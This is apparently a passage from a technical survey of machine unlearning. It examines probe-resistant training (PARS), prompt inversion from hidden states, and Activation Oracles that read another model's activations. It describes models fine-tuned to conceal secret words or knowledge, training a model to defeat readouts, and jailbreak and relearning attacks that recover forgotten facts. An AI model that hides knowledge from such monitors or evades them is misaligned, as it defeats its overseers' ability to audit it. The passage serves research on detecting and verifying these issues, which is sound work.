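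The two kinds of probe differ in what they detect as well as in power. The linear probe can succeed only if the model has computed the answer and represents its letter in the same way for every question. The generative probe tests for the answer's wording and doesn't require the model to have selected an option. R could therefore contain the answer without any linear signal for the letter, as Reisizadeh and colleagues suppose.

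Another possible explanation is that R does not contain the answer, but RMU leaves the question easier to decode from the hidden layers than NPO does. A decoder with some knowledge of biology, either from its starting weights or from its training answers, could then answer more questions from RMU's layers because it can decode more of them. Testing a decoder on the question text alone would show how much of the score comes from the decoder itself.

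### Could the probes have guessed the answers?

*TOFU* is poorly suited to a test that holds out single questions, because the other questions and answers about an author can hint at the missing answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the 20 questions and answers about each author in *TOFU* from one list of attributes, including birthplace, gender, birth year, genre, awards and the parents' professions. The prompt asked for the author's full name in every question, detailed and self-contained answers, and book titles that fit the genre. GPT-4 also had to base the name on birthplace, gender and birth year, so even the name hints at those attributes.

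If the researchers split the 400 questions at random, the decoder trained on about 16 of each author's 20 answers. When a fact in a held-out answer also appears in one other answer about the same author, the decoder would have had about an 80% chance of seeing it in training. With two other answers, the chance is about 96%. The wording of a question can also reveal a fact. One TOFU question printed in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) asks which themes Chukwu Akabueze explores "in his biographical works", which reveals his genre.

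The training answers are part of the attacker's side information K, so I(S;K) is not zero here. If they completely determine a held-out answer, I(S;R|K) is zero even when the probe always gets that answer right. The probe then needs R only to identify the author, and any model that has read the name can provide that. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that cannot be inferred from one another.

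The other benchmarks have weaknesses too. Deeb and Roger found that WMDP has more than one question about some facts, so a random split can put the same fact in both parts. Verbatim recall on MUSE-News is the test least affected by this problem, because the other articles seldom show how a held-out article continues. Even so, a model can reproduce some of an article's wording without having trained on it. Lee and colleagues report that a reference model retrained without the forgotten news articles scores 20.8 for verbatim recall of them and 33.1 for questions about them, compared with 58.4 and 63.9 for the model that had trained on them.

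Several unlearned models produce outputs with almost no verbatim overlap with the articles, scoring well below the 20.8 of a model that was not trained on them. Unlearning has apparently damaged their ability to continue any news story. A probe that only restored ordinary fluency would therefore score higher than these outputs without recovering any forgotten text.

Running the same probes on a retrained reference would settle much of this, but the paper lists only the original and unlearned models as probed. The reference would need only another fine-tuning run on the retained data, because the forgotten material in TOFU and MUSE enters the model through fine-tuning. Holding out whole authors instead of single questions would also help. A decoder trained on 16 authors and tested on four others could still learn how TOFU answers usually sound, but it would have seen no facts about the test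 authors.

### Training against the current probe

PARS stands for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression. It adds the probes' loss to an ordinary unlearning objective and minimises

L_f + α·L_r − γ·L_p.

L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set, L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retained data, and L_p is the average loss of the best decoders for a few chosen layers. L_p has a minus sign, so the model learns to make these decoders fail. The experiments use layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of the small Llama model for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of the larger one for MUSE-News. The weights are α = 6 and γ = 0.5 for TOFU, and α = 4 and γ = 0.75 for MUSE-News.

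L_p must be the loss of the best decoder, not a fixed one. Suppose S has eight equally likely values. A decoder that ignores R has a loss of 3 bits, so the best decoder's loss can never exceed 3 bits. If the model raises it to 3 bits, the usable information for this family of decoders is zero. A fixed decoder's loss can rise much further without any loss of information. For example, if a decoder reads a binary S from the sign of a coordinate and the model flips that sign, the decoder becomes confidently wrong every time, but a newly trained one would be right every time. PARS therefore needs to keep its decoders close to their best while the model changes, and training neural networks doesn't prove that it does.

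The extra decoders increase graphics memory use by about 50% on TOFU and 15% on MUSE-News. Training takes two hours longer than with NPO on each benchmark. The total is three hours for one benchmark and four for the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which.

### Results for PARS

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared PARS with the other methods using the models' outputs and several attacks. In the TOFU results below, lower scores mean better forgetting in every column except the last, where higher scores mean the model kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

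| Model | True answer in output | Leak in 64 samples | True answer after relearning | Overlap after jailbreak | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | not applicable | 0.306 | 30.9 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 0.260 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 0.219 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 0.237 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 0.241 | 35.4 |
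| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 0.198 | 34.7 |

For the jailbreak, the researchers searched for a string of tokens that, appended to a question, makes the model produce the forgotten answers. PARS has the lowest score in three of the four attack and output columns, but its lead over SimNPO in the first column is only 2.6 points, which is about one standard error if each score is a share of 400 questions.

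The abstract's claim that PARS outperforms all the other methods under relearning does not hold on TOFU, where PARS ties with NPO at 20.4. The attack also weakened PARS more, raising its score by 7.4 points in 75 training steps, compared with 1.8 for NPO.

The original model had not learned the authors very firmly either. By this measure, it gave the true answer only 26.7% of the time, although the leak in 64 samples was 84.3. After PARS, the leak was still 73.7. Part of this may be guessing, since 64 attempts give a model a good chance of naming an author's genre correctly. A retrained reference would show how high a model scores by guessing alone, but the results do not include one for either benchmark.

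On MUSE-News, PARS does better after relearning. Verbatim recall and knowledge recall both measure overlap with the forgotten news articles, and knowledge recall does so using questions about them.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Leak in 64 samples | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge after relearning | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | not applicable | not applicable | 55.2 |
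| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 57.1 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 88.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

According to the paper's text, PARS reduces verbatim recall by 61% and knowledge recall by 19% compared with SAM after relearning, but the table shows smaller reductions of about 35% (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10% (from 50.1 to 45.3). The improvement in verbatim recall is still large, and PARS has the lowest jailbreak score (0.093, compared with 0.096 for SAM). But every method, including PARS, lost about a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to retain, whereas a retrained reference lost almost none in Lee and colleagues' tests.

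The relearning scores mix recovery of suppressed text with new learning, because the attacker trains on part of the forget set and the researchers then test on the whole set. For gradient difference and SimNPO, verbatim recall after the attack is well above the original model's 56.3, so the models must have learned some of the text anew during the attack. PARS may resist relearning partly because it makes the model slower to learn these articles, which would be useful but is not the same as removing them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning easily restores a model's original behaviour, and takes this as a sign that unlearning suppresses information without erasing it. Testing only on articles that the attacker did not use would separate recovery from new learning.

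PARS scores far lower than the other methods on Min-K%++, a membership test that measures how unlikely a text's least expected tokens are under the model, in standard deviations from its average prediction. On TOFU's forget set, the average score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting. But Lee and colleagues point out that abnormally low probabilities on forgotten text can also reveal membership, and that the right target is the retrained reference's score. An attacker looking for signs of deletion would immediately notice a score near −100. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, report that unlearning also leaves detectable traces in responses to unrelated prompts.

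### Why resisting these probes certifies nothing about others

PARS lowers the information that its own decoders can extract from four layers. As with any probe, the decoders' loss gives only an upper bound on H(S|R), but a certificate requires a lower bound. If PARS's best decoder has a loss of 3 bits on a 3-bit secret, H(S|R) could still be anywhere from 0 to 3 bits.

Other attackers can use larger decoders, more data or more training time than the training probes did. They can also read layers that PARS did not protect, such as the first 24 layers of the MUSE-News model, or combine several layers, which can reveal a secret that no single layer contains. SAM has a similar limitation, since it prepares the model for weight changes up to a distance ρ and an attacker can train further than that.

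An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to bring out facts that its activations don't show. The results tables don't include what newly trained probes recover from PARS. A fairer test would freeze the PARS model, train new decoders of several kinds on all its layers, and compare the results with those from the same decoders on a retrained reference model. Success would be stronger evidence of removal, but only for the decoders tried.

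The theorem's upper limit holds because the model samples the next token at random and because the insensitive direction limits how far S can shift the token's probabilities. Proving a similar limit for R would require noise of known strength in the representation and a proven limit on how far S can shift the representation. PARS provides neither, so there is no upper limit on I(S;R) to use in Fano's inequality.

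## Language models that read another model's activations

PARS trains a model against one set of decoders, so a better decoder may still read more. How much more depends on what R contains, which almost always includes the full text of the prompt. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final representation.

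### Different prompts give different representations

Let X be the prompt and R the hidden state at its last token, from which the model predicts the next token. The map from X to R is injective if no two prompts produce the same R. The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
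- Its components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes each of them near every point. This excludes functions with a kink, such as ReLU.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

With probability one, all prompts up to the maximum length then have different last-token states, both before and after training.

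The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight w and the squared distance were (w − 2)², the two states would be identical only at w = 2, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on that value.

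A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts shows that the distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's vector through to the output. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide still has zero volume.

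Training preserves this property. A gradient step can stretch or bend regions of weight space, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights still have a continuous distribution after the step, so they almost surely avoid the values that cause collisions.

The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. A state of 4096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more 4000-token prompts than states, and some prompts must produce the same state. However, nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text carries much less than 17 bits per token.

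Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 passages of text and code and found none. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took ten prompts with very similar states and added every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs for each of two small models, and they again found no collisions.

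### Recovering the prompt

The inversion algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

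On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not rely on the text making sense.

Recovering the prompt is harder for an attacker who has only the last-token state. The theorem implies that this state identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient decoding to future work. The information is in R, so it counts in Fano's inequality even if nobody can yet use all of it.

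### What rounding and noise change

A proof that the states differ does not establish how far apart they are. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measures this for LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. One measure is the distance between the closest states. Von Strauss also divides the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, and examines the pairs with the lowest ratios.

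No sampled prompts collided at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits caused a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. The lowest ratios also fell as prompts became longer, so some pairs of long prompts are harder to tell apart. Distances grew with depth, but von Strauss attributes this to longer vectors because the distances stayed roughly constant across layers after rescaling.

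When two prompts collide, the activations can't be used to tell which one the user wrote, but a few collisions among many thousands of prompts hardly change the average uncertainty H(X|R). Rounding the weights instead of the activations adds even less uncertainty, because it produces a slightly different model whose activations are not rounded. SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly from each of two models with 4-bit weights.

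Noise is more effective at preventing recovery if it is strong enough. SIPIT still recovers the prompt exactly if the noise moves the state at each position by less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens. With more noise, exact recovery is no longer certain, but an attacker can still make good guesses. If two equally likely prompts have states a distance D apart and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate, the best attacker guesses correctly with probability Φ(D/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

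The smallest distance D between two states in Llama's last layer is 0.62. With σ = 0.1, the noise vector in 4096 dimensions is about ten times as long as D, yet the attacker is still right 99.9% of the time, because only the noise along the line between the two states matters. Limiting accuracy to 52% requires σ ≈ 6.2. Almost all other pairs are further apart and need more noise. Such noise would put an upper limit on I(S;R), but the model would also have to work with the noisy states.

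### Why Fano's inequality cannot certify removal of what the prompt reveals

If S is an attribute of the input, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;R) ≤ I(S;X), because the model computes R from X. If R also determines X, the same inequality holds in the other direction, so

I(S;R) = I(S;X).

When a job application states the applicant's sex, H(S|R) is therefore zero, and the minimum error rate from Fano's inequality is zero too. If the text only hints at the applicant's sex and leaves 0.6 bit of uncertainty, every attacker is wrong at least 14.6% of the time. But that limit comes from the text, so it would also apply to an attacker who had only the text.

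In the same idealised setting, a model that has undergone unlearning by gradient descent usually still gives every question about a forgotten person its own state. Von Strauss extends the argument about training to other smooth optimizers, but not to those that clip gradients or use low-precision updates. RMU pushes the states for hazardous text towards a common vector, but does not necessarily make them identical.

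Linear erasure usually leaves the prompts distinct as well. LEACE merges two states only if the difference between them lies entirely within the directions it removes. A developer who wants I(S;R) below I(S;X) has to add a step that the theorem does not cover, such as strong noise, coarse rounding or a function designed to give records from different groups the same output.

None of this shows that a fact remains in the weights. The theorem compares different prompts under the same weights, so it applies when S is an attribute of the input, not when S is a stored fact. Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss the Hamburg data protection commissioner's view that a model's weights are not personal data. They say this view concerns training data, whereas their result concerns the text users enter.

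### Activation Oracles

To find out whether R also reflects facts from the weights, a researcher can train another language model to read it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with models that answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the placeholder's own state h becomes

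h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds:

- About 600,000 examples asked for the text just before or after the tokens that produced the activations.
- Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, for example whether a statement was true or a review was positive.
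- The remaining 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as which personality to adopt.

Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models, but the tests used fine-tuned models with secrets.

In the first test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In the second test, a model followed a hidden instruction that it received in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. In the third test, the secret was the user's gender, and the oracle again did better than the earlier internal methods.

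On two of the three tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that needs no access to activations, which was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is". The injectivity theorem already implies that R contains the encoded instruction, because the instruction is part of the prompt, but it doesn't cover the secret word or the gender, which come from fine-tuning.

Another test used models that had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The researchers gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for attributes such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Yet the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. An oracle's failure is therefore poor evidence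 that the model lacks a fact. The fact may also be in the weights but absent from the activations when the prompt contains only a name.

Even 14% accuracy proves that the activations contain some information about the attributes. Each value of an attribute often belonged to only three to five people, which suggests about 25 values. If these were equally common and the oracle could learn them only from the activations, Fano's inequality implies that the activations carried at least 0.12 of the 4.6 bits in each attribute. At 35% accuracy, the lower bound would be 0.73 bits.

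### How reliable are the oracles?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles, which were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. Every oracle was more accurate when choosing from fixed options, and one was more than twice as accurate. This format also gave the most useful confidence scores. When the oracles answered freely, the best-calibrated confidence measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

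*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that the oracles gave confident but invented answers when asked for more detail. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, fed in activations from more layers and altered the injection formula. They describe the capability gains as marginal, although the oracles became noticeably easier to use.

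Oracles can nevertheless be very accurate in favourable conditions. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some versions gave helpful clues, while others refused to reveal anything. An oracle trained only on the unmodified model named the exact word 93% of the time when it read the activations of a helpful version giving a clue.

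The clue may explain part of this result, since an oracle that decodes a description of something growing on a tree can guess "leaf". But recovery also remained strong when the helpful versions wrote uninformative text, which is harder to explain this way. Recovery was weaker from the versions that refused. The study also shows that a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report a concept present in the activations.

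### What the reader already knows

A language model is a stronger reader than a linear probe because it can combine many features and answer questions it wasn't specifically trained on. It also has a large memory of its own. By the injectivity theorem, R identifies the question, so a good enough reader can decode the question from R and answer it from its own memory.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reader's success could be explained without the activations. They used Latent Interpretation Tuning, the training method that Activation Oracles build on, and asked factual questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama reader with access to the activations averaged 64% accuracy, and the same model given only the text also scored 64%. With Ministral, the text-only version scored 68%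 and the version with activations scored 61%.

The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. On most of the six question-answering benchmarks, this did about as well as reading the activations directly. These benchmarks therefore cannot show whether the model reading the activations used any of the target model's knowledge.

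The reader's memory is part of K. The table shows what the reader's success can prove in four cases. In each case, the question is fixed, S is an answer chosen uniformly at random from 1024 values, and we assume that the reader decodes R perfectly.

| What R contains | Does the reader know the answer? | Reader's success | I(S;R) | I(S;R\|K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | No | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
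| The question only | Yes | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The question and the answer | No | 100% | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The question and the answer | Yes | 100% | 10 bits | 0 |

The last three rows have the same success rate, but in the second row the target has lost the fact completely. When the reader can already produce the answer on its own, its success does not show whether the target kept the fact.

### Three controls

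The simplest control is to give the reader the question as text, without activations. If it does just as well, the activations provide no evidence of retained knowledge. The two versions should have similar training, because a reader trained to give short answers may score higher for that reason alone. In Li and colleagues' tests, an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalised the model without activations because it was wordier.

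A second control is to run the same reader on a retrained reference model. If the reader scores 60% on the reference and 75% on the unlearned model, the extra 15 points are evidence of retention. The comparison is more informative when restricted to facts the reader does not already know. If these facts make up 40% of the questions and account for all the extra correct answers, the reader gets 37.5% of them right. With 1024 equally likely answers, Fano's inequality then implies that R contains at least 2.8 bits of information about each of these facts on average.

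This comparison assumes that the reader can decode questions equally well from both models. If unlearning distorts the activations so much that the reader recognises only half the questions, its score from memory drops from 60% to 30%, and this drop could hide a real leak. Asking the reader to repeat the question would reveal the problem.

A retrained reference is often unavailable. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using the original model's activations for an unknown name instead, such as those for "Who is Jaime Vasquez?" in place of "Who is Harry Potter?". These activations may be a reasonable training target, but they are a poor control when the reader model was itself trained on text about Harry Potter. The reader can answer the Harry Potter question from its own training but not the Vasquez question, so its scores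 would differ even if the target model had forgotten both.

The third control is to use invented facts that the reader can neither have learned elsewhere nor guess. Li and colleagues first invented people whose attributes fitted their names. The reader named the country of origin 72% of the time, twice as often as a model without activations. When they shuffled the attributes so that names gave no hint, the two scores fell to 3% and 2%. The reader's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. With wholly fictional names and attributes, both scores were zero.

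In another test, the reader had learned the invented biographies but the target had not. The reader still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues conclude that these answers came from what the reader itself had learned. That is plausible for the higher scores, but each attribute had at most ten values, so a reader that had learned only the list of values could score 10% or more by guessing.

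### Choosing a reader for an unlearned model

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles start from the target model as it was before fine-tuning. If an auditor testing unlearning also started from the original model, the oracle would contain every fact that the developer wanted to remove. If the auditor started from the unlearned model instead, the oracle's training could restore suppressed knowledge, and the oracle might then answer from its own weights rather than from the activations. An oracle based on an unrelated model would avoid both problems but may not be able to read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the factual questions, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama reader.

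An auditor could train the oracle on a base model, then teach a copy of that model invented facts and apply unlearning to the copy. The oracle would be related closely enough to the copy to read its activations, but would never have seen the facts. A second copy of the base model, taught only the retained facts, would serve as the reference. The auditor should also test the oracle on the first copy before unlearning. If the oracle recovers only 14% of the facts then, a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the facts were removed.

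As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an Activation Oracle or a similar reader on an unlearned model. The layer-wise generative probes in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* come close, but each is a lightweight decoder that starts from the unlearned model's own output layer and probably contains less outside knowledge than a full language model.

The most similar other test, from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), uses a linear readout. It adapts a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the method takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. The method computes the average difference between the states of correct and incorrect options on questions the model can answer. For a new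 question, it picks the option whose state lies furthest along the direction of that difference.

The readout distinguished hidden answers from missing ones fairly well. For models that had learned to conceal their knowledge, it found the correct option 85% to 93% of the time in most tests. After RMU, its accuracy on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. On Qwen2.5, its accuracy fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and to 38% after NPO. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell to 34%, but accuracy on biology questions also fell, from 91% to 68%.

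A single direction fitted to other questions can store little factual information, so a high score would be good evidence that the target model represents the answer. A low score is much weaker evidence of removal. Dingeto treats it as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but acknowledges that fine-tuning may restore some of it and that a model can be trained to defeat the readout. The retraining attacks showed that much of the knowledge can remain in the weights after RMU. With four equally likely options, an accuracy of 39% is compatible with having between about 0.07 bit and the full 2 bits of information about the answer.
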